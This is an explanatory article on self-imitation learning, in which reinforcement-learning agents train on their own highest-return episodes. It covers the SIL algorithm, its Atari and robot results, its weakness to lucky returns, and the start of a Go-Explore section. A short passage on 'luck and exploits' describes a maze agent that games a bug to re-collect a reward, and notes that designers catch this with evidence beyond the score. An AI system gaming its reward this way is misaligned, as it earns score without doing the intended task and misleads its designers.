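# Self-imitation learning: training an agent on its own highest-return episodes

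## How an agent learns from its own best episodes

Self-imitation learning is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns a task by trial and error. The agent attempts the task many times and receives a numerical reward for what it achieves. A self-imitation method stores these attempts, picks the ones that scored best and trains the agent to repeat what it did in them, so no human has to demonstrate the task.

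The technique has spread under several names. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, counts rejection sampling in language models and return-conditioned models such as the Decision Transformer as versions of it. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, add robots that fine-tune on the successful outcomes of their own practice sessions. Part of the technique's appeal is that once someone has separated the good attempts from the bad, ordinary supervised learning is enough to train the agent. However, a high score can have causes other than good behavior. The usual alternative, on-policy reinforcement learning, uses fresh attempts, both good and bad, and therefore needs a great deal of data.

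### A maze with a key and a door

For example, an agent might be placed in a small grid maze with a key in one corner and a locked door in another. It earns 1 point for picking up the key and 10 for opening the door, and it has 50 moves. The *state* is the agent's current situation, which here means the square it stands on and whether it holds the key. An *action* is a move up, down, left or right. The *policy*, usually a neural network with parameters $\theta$, gives the probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ of each action $a$ in each state $s$. An *episode* is one complete attempt, from the first move until the door opens or the moves run out. Many papers call it a rollout or trajectory instead.

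The *return* $G_t$ is the total reward from step $t$ to the end of the episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose the agent takes the key on its fourth move and opens the door on its tenth, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The return from the start is $0.9^3 \times 1 + 0.9^9 \times 10$, or about 4.6. The return from the moment the agent has the key is about 5.9. Because each step has its own return, a method can copy the good second half of an episode without copying a clumsy first half.

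The *value estimate* $V(s)$ is the agent's prediction of its average return from state $s$ under its current policy. For a beginner that mostly wanders, the value of the starting square might be 0.5. The *advantage* of an action is the average return after taking it, $Q(s,a)$, minus $V(s)$. Agents seldom have the exact $Q(s,a)$, so they often substitute the return of a single episode, which here gives an advantage of 4.6 − 0.5 = 4.1. This estimate is noisy because it depends on the nine later moves and any chance events as well as on the first move.

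*Policy entropy*, $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$, measures how varied the policy's actions are in state $s$. It is 1.39 when four moves are equally likely, but falls to 0.17 when one move has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. At that point the agent does nearly the same thing every time. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If the agent opens the door in 5% of independent episodes, pass@1 is 5% and pass@20 is 64%, so a batch of 20 episodes has a 64% chance of containing a success for the agent to imitate.

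### Learning from good and bad episodes alike

On-policy methods adjust the policy by a gradient, the direction in which a small change of $\theta$ raises the expected return $J(\theta)$ fastest. The classic version is REINFORCE with a baseline, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes as

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} \big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

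The last factor is the direction that makes action $a_t$ more likely, and the bracket in front of it sets the size and sign of the step. The action becomes more likely if the return was above the baseline $b$ and less likely if it was below. A common baseline is the value estimate, which makes the bracket an estimate of the advantage. Subtracting the baseline makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average.

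The expectation is over episodes $\tau$ produced by the current policy, which is what "on-policy" means. Each update changes the policy, so the old episodes no longer fit the formula. REINFORCE therefore discards each batch after a single update, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) explains. If the agent opens the door once in a thousand episodes, that success contributes to only one update. In *Self-Imitation Learning*, Oh, Guo and colleagues (2018) designed their method for such cases, where an agent occasionally picks up the key but does not use the experience often enough to go on to explore what the key opens.

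Three refinements of REINFORCE are the standard comparisons. A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains a second predictor, the critic, to estimate $V(s)$ and uses that estimate as the baseline. This lowers the variance of the gradient, according to the benchmark *RL4CO* (2023). The version that Oh and colleagues started from also adds a small entropy bonus to keep the policy from converging too early.

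PPO (proximal policy optimization) takes several gradient steps on each batch. It weights each advantage by the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent collected the data. It clips this ratio to a narrow range around 1 to limit how far one batch can move the policy. Lambert says one to four steps per batch is common.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), designed for language models, has no critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the correct ones get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

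### Copying, and the loop around it

Behavior cloning is supervised learning applied to actions. Given a dataset $D$ of states and the actions somebody took in them, it minimizes

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big],$$

which is small when the policy gives high probability to the recorded actions. The formula contains no reward. Every recorded action counts the same, so the quality of the result rests entirely on what went into $D$. In ordinary behavior cloning that is the work of an expert. In *filtered* behavior cloning it is the agent's own episodes, minus the ones that fail some test, the success filter. The same procedure in language models goes by the name of rejection sampling fine-tuning.

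The loop has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record a batch of episodes.
2. Score them and select the best.
3. Train the policy to make the selected actions more likely.
4. Go back to the first step with the new policy.

Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in its field. In a typical round, the model writes 10 to 30 or more answers to each prompt, a separate reward model scores them all, and fine-tuning uses the top ones. The top answers can be chosen for each prompt or across all prompts. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four answers each, choosing the best answer per prompt gives one training example for every prompt. Choosing the five best answers overall gives two for one prompt and none for another, whose answers all scored low. Choosing overall can therefore drop the hardest problems from training.

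What a round of the loop does to the policy has an exact form when success is a yes-or-no matter. By Bayes' rule, the share of action $a$ among successful episodes that pass through state $s$ is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)},$$

where $Q$ and $V$ are now probabilities of success. Take a junction in the maze where turning left leads to success 20% of the time and turning right 10%, and the agent starts by turning each way equally often. After one round it turns left 67% of the time, after two rounds 80%, after three 89%. If the two options are close, progress is very slow: Russo gives the case of two slot machines that pay out with probability 0.495 and 0.505, where one round closes only 1% of the gap to the best policy. He also proves that the exact update never lowers the success rate. When it fails, it fails by hardly moving.

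Brun and Sun prove that repeated rounds converge to the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy has some probability of trying. An action that starts with zero probability stays at zero, because the agent cannot copy what it has never done. These results assume exact averages, without the sampling error and neural network present in real training. Oh and colleagues also warn of a simpler problem, in which the agent keeps collecting a small reward near the start and doesn't find a larger one further away.

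Most of this was already in two older lines of work, episodic control and reward-weighted regression. Episodic control comes from a model of memory in the brain that Lengyel and Dayan described in *Hippocampal Contributions to Control*. The agent remembers the sequence of actions that led to an unusually large reward and repeats it whenever it reaches a state in that sequence. In their simulations, this beat planning with a noisy model of the environment when experience was scarce, but did rather poorly once experience was plentiful. *Model-Free Episodic Control* (Blundell, Uria and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to Atari games, using a table of the highest return seen for each state and action. It learned faster at first than the deep networks of the time on all five games tested. Reward-weighted regression uses the cloning loss with each action weighted by its reward, so poor episodes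 count for less but there is no cutoff. Peters and Schaal (2007) developed it for simulated robot arms in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, building on earlier work by Dayan and Hinton. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) showed in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* that with returns as weights, its exact update is the same $\pi Q / V$ as above, provided that all rewards are positive.

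### Where the methods differ

Methods built on this loop differ in what they store, how they identify success, whether they reuse old data, and whether they learn from failed episodes. The table includes the on-policy methods for comparison.

| Method | What it stores | How it judges success | Reuse of old data | Effect of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, A2C | Current batch | Return against a baseline | None | Make their actions less likely |
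| PPO | Current batch | Return against a learned value estimate | A few steps, then discards | Make their actions less likely |
| GRPO | Current group of answers | Reward against the group's mean | A few steps, then discards | Make their actions less likely |
| Self-imitation learning (SIL) | States, actions and returns in a replay buffer | Return above the current value estimate | Repeated, across many policies | None in the imitation step |
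| Filtered behavior cloning | Episodes that pass the filter | Answer check, threshold or ranking | Many steps within a round | Dropped from the data |
| Reward-weighted regression | Current batch | Return as a weight | Fresh batch each round | Count for little |
| Episodic control | Best return per state and action | Highest return so far | Until the table is full | None if a better result is on record |

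The distinctions in the last column are not clear-cut. Filtered cloning never trains on a failed episode, but it still makes actions that often fail less likely, because they appear less often among the successes and probabilities must sum to one. Copying and policy gradients also overlap. With yes-or-no rewards, a single cloning step on fresh successes points in the same direction as a REINFORCE step. The methods differ when training continues on the same successes after the policy has changed.

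### Luck and exploits

A high return can mislead in two ways, which call for different remedies. A *lucky episode* has a high return by chance, and the same behavior would score lower on average. An *exploit* is behavior that reliably earns reward in a way the designers did not intend.

A modified maze shows the effect of luck. Once the agent has the key, it can cross thin ice to a prize of 10 or walk around to a guaranteed prize of 5. The ice holds only one time in ten, and if it breaks, the episode ends with nothing. If we ignore discounting and the point for the key, crossing the ice earns 1 on average and walking earns 5, so an agent that chooses each half the time averages 3. If the success filter keeps only episodes with a return above 5, every episode that passes is a successful crossing. The cloned policy therefore crosses every time and averages 1. Reward-weighted regression on the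 same batch instead learns to walk five times in six and averages 4.3.

Copying successes therefore turns luck into habit only when the failures of the same behavior are left out. A high threshold leaves them out, and Russo finds that raising the threshold helps up to a point and then starts to favor actions with poor averages and volatile outcomes. A small sample can leave them out too. For example, if the agent has crossed the ice once and it held, the record contains only a success. Episodic control is the extreme case. Blundell and colleagues acknowledge that an entry in their table can never decrease, which makes the method unsuited to environments that involve chance. One good crossing would leave a return of 10 in the table however often the agent fell in afterwards. Storing the latest return instead performed worse in their preliminary experiments, on games where chance plays little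 part.

Running the behavior again exposes luck. Imitation repeats the actions but, in Russo's words, "cannot re-create the luck", and twenty more crossings would average about 1. On-policy training does this check automatically, because a policy that starts to favor the ice soon produces failures, and training on them makes it favor the ice less. In text generation the environment adds no randomness, since each word is simply appended to the ones before it, but a model can still guess correctly by luck. If it guesses the right option in a multiple-choice question, it will score again by repeating the same words to the same question, so exposing the luck requires sampling new answers or asking new questions.

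An exploit passes all of these tests. Suppose the maze has a bug, and stepping off the key's square and back on gives the point again. An agent that reaches the key on its fourth move and then steps back and forth collects 24 points in its 50 moves, compared with 11 for taking the key and opening the door. It will collect 24 the next time as well, so more episodes would only confirm the score. The return is accurate and the advantage is real. REINFORCE or PPO would reinforce the behavior just as filtered cloning would, though a method with a replay buffer can train on a single discovery of it many times. To catch the exploit, the designers need evidence besides the reward, such as a record of whether the door opened.

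## Self-imitation learning on Atari games

In 2018, Oh and colleagues introduced self-imitation learning (SIL), which gave the family of methods its name. They added a self-imitation step to A2C and tested it on Atari 2600 games, a common benchmark for reinforcement learning. The agent sees the last four screen frames and earns points as a human player would. In some games, random button presses score often, but in hard-exploration games such as Montezuma's Revenge, the first points come only after a long series of correct moves. SIL has since become a component of larger systems, including Go-Explore and agents built on language models.

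### Copying what beat expectations

SIL keeps a *replay buffer*, which holds up to 100,000 steps from past episodes. Each entry consists of a state $s$, the action $a$ that the agent took there and the return $R$ that followed (the $G_t$ of the earlier formulas), which the agent can calculate once the game is over. Training on an entry uses one loss for the policy and one for the value estimate:

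$$L_{\text{policy}} = -\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big(R - V_\theta(s)\big)_+ \qquad L_{\text{value}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big(R - V_\theta(s)\big)_+\Big)^2$$

Here $(x)_+$ stands for $\max(x, 0)$, so a negative gap counts as zero.

The policy loss is the behavior-cloning loss with each action weighted by how much the return exceeded the value estimate. In the maze, if an episode has a return of 4.6 from a square with a value estimate of 0.5, the action taken there gets a weight of 4.1. Once the agent reliably earns 4.6 from that square, $V$ has risen to 4.6 and the entry has no further effect. An episode with a return of 0.2 from that square never has any effect, whereas A2C would make its actions less likely. The success filter is therefore the agent's own value estimate, and it becomes stricter as the agent improves.

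Many entries in the buffer have a gap $(R - V)_+$ of zero, so sampling the buffer uniformly would waste most of the computation. Oh and colleagues instead use prioritized replay, which samples entries with larger gaps more often.

SIL alternates with A2C. In the Atari experiments, 16 copies of the game ran in parallel for five steps each, and the agent made one ordinary A2C update on all 80 of these new steps, good and bad. It then made four self-imitation updates, each on 512 steps from the buffer. Each round used about 26 stored steps for every new one.

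### Past returns as a lower bound

Oh and colleagues justify the two losses by deriving them from a form of Q-learning, in which an agent learns the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action. They work in entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus of $\alpha$ times the policy entropy to the reward at every step. Let $Q^*$ be the action value under the best possible policy. No other policy can do better on average, so for any policy $\mu$ that produced the stored data,

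$$Q^*(s,a) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[R \mid s,a\big],$$

where $R$ now includes the entropy bonuses. If the current estimate $Q_\theta$ lies below the return that $\mu$ earned, it is too low and ought to rise. If it lies above, the return gives no reason to change it, since a better policy might have earned more. The corresponding loss is

$$L_{\text{lb}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big(R - Q_\theta(s,a)\big)_+\Big)^2\Big],$$

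and Oh and colleagues call the procedure lower-bound soft Q-learning.

A2C has no separate network for $Q$, only a policy and a value estimate. In the entropy-regularized setting, however, the best policy satisfies $Q^*(s,a) = V^*(s) + \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$, so $Q_\theta$ can be put together from A2C's two outputs in the same way. The gradient of the loss then splits into a policy part and a value part:

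$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{lb}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R - Q_\theta(s,a)\big)_+\big(\alpha\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) + \nabla_\theta V_\theta(s)\big)\Big].$$

As $\alpha$ goes to zero, $Q_\theta$ approaches $V_\theta$, and the two parts take the form of the two SIL losses, but with different weights. In the derivation, the policy part is multiplied by $\alpha$, which also goes to zero. The Atari experiments used a weight of 1 for the policy loss and 0.01 for the value loss.

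The inequality concerns an average return, but a buffer entry holds the return of a single episode. In a deterministic environment, repeating the same actions from the same state would bring the same rewards, so the best policy must achieve at least that return, even if the old policy chose those actions at random. In an environment with chance events, one episode can get a higher return than any policy achieves on average, in which case its return is not a lower bound. Oh and colleagues mention the need for a deterministic environment only in passing, when justifying the loss. Tang (2020), in *Self-Imitation Learning via Generalized Lower Bound Q-learning*, points out that replacing the average with a single return biases the estimate, especially when returns vary widely.

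### A lottery in the replay buffer

Suppose an agent makes a single choice between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1. Action B always gives 5. The agent picks each action half the time, and its value estimate is accurate at 3. Over 200 typical plays, the buffer collects one reward of 100, 99 zeros and 100 fives. Self-imitation learning ignores the zeros because they are below the estimate. The reward of 100 is 97 above the estimate, and each five is 2 above it.

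If the agent samples the buffer evenly, the average push toward A is 0.005 × 97, or about 0.49, and the push toward B is 0.5 × 2, or 1.0. B gets the larger push because it is much more common. Prioritized sampling reverses the order. The agent draws the win 48.5 times as often as any one of the fives, so the gap counts twice, once in the sampling and once in the loss. The relative pushes become 0.005 × 97², or about 47, for A and 0.5 × 2², or 2, for B.

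Oh and colleagues used milder settings. They raised the gap to the power 0.6 before sampling, and they partly corrected for oversampling by shrinking the updates from entries that the agent draws often. The correction was weaker in their hard-exploration experiments (0.1) than in their run on 49 games (0.4). With either setting, A stays ahead in this example:

| Sampling | Push toward A | Push toward B |
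|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.49 | 1.0 |
| In proportion to the gap | 47 | 2.0 |
| Power 0.6, correction 0.1 | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| Power 0.6, correction 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

Only the ratio within each row matters, because sampling also rescales the totals.

The value loss adds to the problem because it can only raise $V$. On its own it would push $V$ toward 100, the highest return in the buffer. In *Self-Imitation Learning from Demonstrations*, Pshikhachev, Egorov and colleagues (2022) describe how the critic can end up estimating the highest return instead of the expected one when returns vary by chance. Once $V$ passes 5, the returns of 5 no longer exceed it, so the winning ticket is the only entry left to copy. An agent that always chose A would average 1 per play instead of 5.

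The A2C updates have the opposite effect. Their value loss is an ordinary squared error, so returns below $V$ also count, and $V$ moves back toward the average return of fresh plays, which is 3 while the agent picks each action half the time. The A2C policy update also includes the losing tickets. Even if $V$ has risen to 6, fresh plays of A return 5 less than $V$ on average and plays of B only 1 less, so the policy shifts toward B. If the agent started choosing A nearly every time, its fresh returns would average about 1, $V$ would fall toward 1, and any returns of 5 still in the buffer would exceed $V$ again.

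Which effect is stronger depends on how many imitation updates the agent makes and how heavily it weights them. The correction also requires the agent to make new visits to the states concerned. Pshikhachev and colleagues fill the buffer with demonstrations from another player, and they warn that value estimates may rise without limit in demonstrated states that the agent never reaches.

Ferret, Pietquin and Geist (2020), in *Self-Imitation Advantage Learning*, describe Atari games as nearly deterministic unless the experimenter adds randomness. The scores that Oh and colleagues report therefore come from games that nearly meet the method's assumption of determinism, and they hardly test how it performs when that assumption fails.

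### From the key to the treasure

The first test was a small gridworld in which the agent has to pick up a key, use it to open a door and collect the treasure behind the door. A2C was stuck for a long time on a policy that only opened the door. With SIL, the agent quickly learned to open the door after it had done so by chance, so it found the treasure more often.

A second version placed two apples worth 1 point each near the start, with a limit of 50 steps. Many agents learned to collect only the two apples. Only A2C with both SIL and a count-based exploration bonus consistently learned to collect everything. The bonus is an extra reward of $\beta/\sqrt{N(s)}$ for entering a state that the agent has visited $N(s)$ times. It made the agent reach the treasure more often, and SIL made the agent repeat those successes. Gangwani, Liu and Peng (2018) describe the same weakness in *Learning Self-Imitating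 Diverse Policies*, using a maze with a large reward in one corner and a much smaller one in the opposite direction. An agent that finds the small reward first can imitate that success and may never look for the large one. The resulting policy is poor even though the return it imitates is accurate and didn't come from luck.

On seven hard-exploration Atari games, Oh and colleagues compared SIL with three published agents that use count-based bonuses:

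| Game | A2C + SIL | A3C-CTS | Reactor-PixelCNN | SimHash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,500 | 273 | 100 | 75 |
| Freeway | 34 | 30 | 32 | 33 |
| Hero | 33,069 | 15,210 | 28,000 | – |
| Private Eye | 8,684 | 99 | 200 | – |
| Gravitar | 2,722 | 239 | 1,600 | 482 |
| Frostbite | 6,439 | 352 | 4,800 | 5,214 |
| Venture | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 445 |

SIL had the best score on six of the seven games, without using an exploration bonus. In those six, even random play occasionally earned a reward, and the agent could imitate that play and explore further from there. On Venture, the agent never earned a point in training, so it had no rewarded play to imitate.

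These scores are sensitive to the settings. In the run on 49 games, SIL scored 1,100 on Montezuma's Revenge and only 661 on Private Eye. The higher scores came with the weaker correction for oversampling, which gives rare high returns more influence. This helps in a nearly deterministic game, but in the lottery it favors the losing action more strongly.

### Forty-nine games and a control

Across 49 Atari games, after 50 million steps of training on each, the median score was 138.7% of the human level for A2C with SIL and 96.1% for A2C alone. SIL raised the score on 35 of the games, including 11 of 14 hard-exploration games, and beat human experts on 29, compared with 23 for A2C. Some of the largest gains came on games where scoring is easy. On Q*bert, the score rose from about 17,600 to 105,000. Oh and colleagues observed that on such games the agent gets an unusually high score by chance,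 and SIL then learns the behavior immediately. In a nearly deterministic game, copying a chance success helps because the same moves will work again.

A control experiment tested whether any method with a replay buffer would have done as well. The control used the same buffer and priorities as SIL, but applied the standard correction for off-policy data. It multiplied each update by an importance weight, the ratio of current to old action probability that PPO also uses. Its median was 46.8%, less than half that of A2C without any buffer. Oh and colleagues suspect that the weight suppresses the most useful entries. If the old policy chose an action 20% of the time and the current one chooses it 1% of the time, the update shrinks to a twentieth, even though SIL is meant to recover good actions that the policy has abandoned. SIL omits the weight, which the lower-bound argument justifies, but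 again only in a deterministic environment.

Oh and colleagues also combined SIL with PPO on six simulated robot tasks from MuJoCo, which give a reward at every step. SIL helped on three of them (Swimmer, Walker2d and Ant). When they accumulated the reward and delivered it only every 20 steps, PPO did worse both with and without SIL, but the advantage from adding SIL grew. SIL seems to help most when good episodes are rare and ordinary ones give weak feedback.

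On a few games, the agent learned faster than A2C at first but then stuck with a mediocre policy. It finished at about 31,300 on Star Gunner, compared with 57,400 for A2C, and at 311 on James Bond, compared with 399. Doing fewer imitation updates per round, or giving them less weight later in training, fixed the problem. Oh and colleagues reported scores without these adjustments, using one set of hyperparameters for all games.

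### Shorter bounds and stale returns

Later work changed what the agent compares with its value estimate. Tang replaces the full return with $n$ steps of actual reward plus the learned value of the point the agent has reached by then:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{n-1} + \gamma^n Q(s_n, a_n).$$

The original SIL is the case where $n$ has no limit. Suppose the lottery draw happens ten steps after the agent buys its ticket. A five-step bound would then use the ticket's estimated value, about 1 if the estimate is accurate, instead of the 100 from one lucky draw. If the draw happened within five steps, the bound would still include the 100.

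A larger $n$ spreads information faster but raises the variance, because the target uses more actual rewards, which vary more from episode to episode than a learned estimate does. With $\gamma = 0.99$, one-step learning is guaranteed to shrink the error in the value estimates by only 1% per pass, and five-step learning by about 5%. Using several stored steps also introduces bias, because they come from an older policy, so the estimates no longer settle on the current policy's value. Tang proves that with the lower-bound version this bias is mostly upward and never takes the estimate above $Q^*$. This upper bound holds for exact averages, so it does not rule out an estimate inflated by single lucky returns.

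Tang added full-return SIL and the five-step version separately to TD3, an off-policy method for continuous control. The five-step version generally did better across eight simulated robot tasks. The simulators and policies were deterministic, so the experiment shows the benefit of tighter bounds but provides little evidence about the effect of lucky returns. With PPO and delayed rewards, full-return SIL worked much better on Ant, but the five-step version worked much better on Humanoid.

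Ferret and colleagues were concerned with *stale returns*. Early in training, an agent may pick up the key but fail to reach the treasure, and the buffer records a return of zero for every move toward the key. Later the agent reaches the treasure regularly, but the old entries still hold zeros. As the agent improves, more and more stored returns fall below its estimates and the imitation signal fades away. Their method, SAIL, adds a bonus to the reward in off-policy methods such as DQN, which learn only $Q$ and choose the action with the highest value:

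$$\tilde r = r + c\,\Big(\max\big(R,\, Q(s,a)\big) - \max_{a'} Q(s,a')\Big), \qquad c = 0.9.$$

If the stored return is out of date, the current estimate $Q(s,a)$ replaces it. SAIL also drops prioritized sampling, because Ferret and colleagues think it amplifies the effect of chance. It allows negative bonuses and limits all bonuses to between −1 and 1. These changes would help in the lottery. With accurate estimates of 1 for A and 5 for B, a win adds at most 1 to the reward of A, while a loss subtracts about 1, and losses are 99 times as common as wins.

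SAIL raised DQN's score from 392 to 7,912 on Frostbite, from −114 to 10,068 on Private Eye, and from 35 to 989 on Venture. It scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge and did slightly worse than DQN on Q*bert. Part of the gain comes from the formula rather than from past successes. Without the stored return, the bonus reduces to advantage learning, an older technique that reached 2,833 on Frostbite but only 153 on Private Eye.

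In these experiments, the games randomly repeated the agent's previous action 25% of the time, regardless of what it chose. SAIL's median improvement over advantage learning was 6.7% with these repeats and about 12% without them. Ferret and colleagues consider the two results similar, although the improvement was roughly twice as large without repeats. SAIL's scores fell at higher repeat rates, but the experiment could not show how much of the drop came from harm to self-imitation and how much from the games being harder.

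### When there is no success to copy

An agent that has never succeeded, like the one on Venture, has no successes of its own to imitate. *Episodic Self-Imitation Learning with Hindsight* (Dai, Liu and Bharath, 2020) creates them by changing the goals of failed episodes. If a robot arm is supposed to push a block to one spot and pushes it to another, the method relabels the episode as if the second spot had been the goal, and recalculates the rewards. The policy takes the goal as an input, so it learns how to push a block to that second spot. The agent imitates a step only if its return under the new goal is higher than under the original one, and the weight of the imitation loss equals the share of steps that pass this test. As the agent starts to reach its original goals, fewer relabeled steps pass, so imitation has less influence on training and PPO has more.

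Dai and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Fetch robot arm that gets no credit until it reaches the goal. The comparison includes HER, the earlier technique of relabeling single steps, and DDPG, an off-policy method. Success rates at the end of training were:

| Method | Reach | Push | Pick and place | Slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 7.0% | 3.3% | 7.7% |
| PPO + SIL | 22.5% | 7.1% | 3.6% | 1.1% |
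| PPO + SIL + HER | 100% | 6.6% | 3.5% | 27.6% |
| PPO + episodic SIL | 100% | 98.4% | 98.6% | 81.2% |
| DDPG + HER | 100% | 99.6% | 88.8% | 73.3% |

Standard SIL did not meaningfully help PPO on any of the four tasks and badly slowed it on the easiest. Without the test on relabeled returns, performance on three tasks rose at first and then declined, apparently because the agent kept imitating imperfect episodes. But on Slide, where real successes were rarest, the agent learned faster without the test.

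SIL can also learn from demonstrations. Pshikhachev and colleagues placed 25 mediocre demonstrations in its buffer for each of four simulated control tasks with sparse rewards. In the task where a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it, SIL alone scored 0, the demonstrations averaged 63, and SIL with the demonstrations reached 674. The agent surpassed the demonstrations because $V$ eventually rose above their returns, and from then on it imitated only its own better episodes.

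### Self-imitating PPO and other recent versions

*Match or Replay* (Chaudhary, Behera and Mondal, 2026) adds self-imitation to PPO in two forms. MATCH, for tasks with frequent rewards, stores only the best episode so far. It measures how closely each state in the newest episode resembles the states in the best one, using optimal transport, which finds the way to move one set of points onto another with the least total movement. Some training batches then favor the new states that resemble the best episode. The agent still learns from the actions it took in those new states, using their own positive or negative advantages. If the best episode was lucky, training can therefore focus on the wrong part of the task, but the agent does not copy the lucky actions.

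REPLAY, a method for tasks with rare rewards, is closer to the original idea. It keeps the ten best episodes and typically trains PPO on one of them 30% of the time, as if the current policy had just produced it. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces some bias but report stable training.

MATCH outperformed plain PPO and PPO with SIL on ten MuJoCo tasks, and REPLAY outperformed both on maze navigation with sparse rewards. In Animal-AI, a set of 3D arenas that the agent sees only from its own viewpoint, REPLAY did better than PPO, while an adapted version of SIL did worse. Plain PPO sometimes found the goal there, but later updates overwrote what it had learned. Across the MuJoCo tasks, results were best when imitation guided 10% to 30% of the training, and heavier imitation led to worse policies.

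The gains on Atari were small. Chaudhary and colleagues combined REPLAY with random network distillation (RND), which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar screens. Compared with RND alone, the score rose from 3,906 to 4,363 on Gravitar and from 3,282 to 3,589 on Solaris, but fell from 1,859 to 1,813 on Venture. The figures for RND alone come from an earlier paper, so differences in set-up could partly explain changes this small. The combination still avoids SIL's score of zero on Venture, because RND's exploration leads to a first success.

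Two other successors from 2026 change how the agent treats a record episode. Jia and Chen (2026), in *Temporal Self-Imitation Learning*, argue that a high return is a poor sign of success when designers add small rewards for partial progress, since a robot can collect these by lingering near a half-finished task. Their method stores the five fastest successful episodes for each starting configuration and gives a bonus for matching the record time. On 30 robot and gridworld tasks, it had a higher overall success rate than both PPO and a version of SIL with the same replay budget. Because the method checks whether the task is complete, it doesn't select episodes by return alone. But the record time can only get shorter, so where chance plays a part, one lucky run would set it permanently. The damage is limited because a slower success still earns the basic reward and part of the bonus.

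In *Repetition as Reinforcement* (Yamani, Xing and colleagues, 2026), whenever an episode sets a new high score, the agent repeats the same sequence of actions for a fixed number of further episodes, each from a slightly different starting state. All of the resulting steps go into the buffer for ordinary off-policy training, including those from repeats that go badly. On most of eight simulated control tasks, agents with this step learned better than the same methods without it, in a comparison that also included versions with SIL. In the lottery, repeating a winning purchase of A would mostly add zeros to the data, and SIL's clipped losses discard that evidence. On a robot, the evidence is harder to interpret, because a fixed sequence of movements can also fail when the new starting position requires different ones.

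## Go-Explore on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall

SIL needs a first success to imitate, and on Venture it never found one. Go-Explore addresses this by remembering every new place the agent reaches, whether or not it earned points there, and returning to those places to explore further. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) presented the first version. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) extended it to more games and a simulated robot arm.

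The two main test games are Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need hundreds of precise actions between rewards. Pitfall has only 32 treasures in 255 rooms and takes away points for many mistakes. In Pitfall, earlier agents learned to stand still or to pace back and forth near the start.

Go-Explore first searches a simulator for high-scoring episodes. It then trains a policy with PPO, starting from points along those episodes, so the agent also learns from its failures. This produces a policy that doesn't depend on luck more reliably than plain copying does, but it doesn't prevent the policy from learning exploits.

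### Detachment and derailment

Researchers usually dealt with rare rewards by adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, like the count-based bonus that Oh and colleagues combined with SIL. Ecoffet and colleagues suspected that such methods fail for two reasons.

*Detachment* means losing track of a promising area. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze and uses up the exploration bonuses there, then wanders into the east maze by chance and explores all of it. By then, its neural network has forgotten the way to the unexplored half of the west maze, and no bonuses remain along the route to lead it back. A replay buffer could preserve the memory, but it would have to be very large, and large buffers can make training unstable.

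*Derailment* happens when an agent's random exploration stops it from returning to a place it has already found. Most agents explore by taking some random actions throughout an episode. If a place is 500 precise actions away and 1% of actions are random, the agent completes the route without a random action in only 0.7% of attempts. Cutting the rate to 0.1% raises this to 61%, but then the agent hardly explores once it arrives. Ideally, a policy would be certain in familiar states and more varied in new ones, but neural networks are often overconfident in situations they have never seen.

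### Building the archive

The first stage of Go-Explore, the exploration phase, uses a deterministic simulator and needs no neural network. It builds an archive of *cells*, which are groups of similar states. The simplest version shrinks the screen to a small grayscale image (11 by 8 pixels in the 2019 version) and treats screens that produce the same image as one cell. The archive merges situations that call for different actions if the image is too coarse, and fills up with near-duplicates if it is too fine. The 2021 version therefore adjusts the resolution during the run, favoring settings that spread recent screens evenly over a target number of cells.

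Designers can also define the cells with domain knowledge. For Pitfall, these cells recorded the room and the agent's position in it, and for Montezuma's Revenge they also recorded the level and the keys the agent held. Only the search uses this information, and the final policy still chooses its actions from the screen image.

For each cell, the archive stores the actions that led there, a saved copy of the simulator's state, the score so far and the length of the route. The search repeats four steps:

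1. **Select** a cell at random, with a weight of $1/\sqrt{C+1}$, where $C$ counts earlier visits. A cell with 99 visits has about a seventh of the weight of a cell with one visit.
2. **Return** to the cell by loading the saved state.
3. **Explore** with up to 100 random actions. Each has a 95% chance of repeating the previous one, which keeps the agent moving in one direction for longer.
4. **Update** the archive. Add any new cells, and if the agent reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, replace that cell's route and saved state.

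In the maze with the key and the door, random moves would eventually lead to the key, and "on this square, holding the key" would become a cell. Later searches could start from there, so the agent would not have to find the key again each time it looked for the door.

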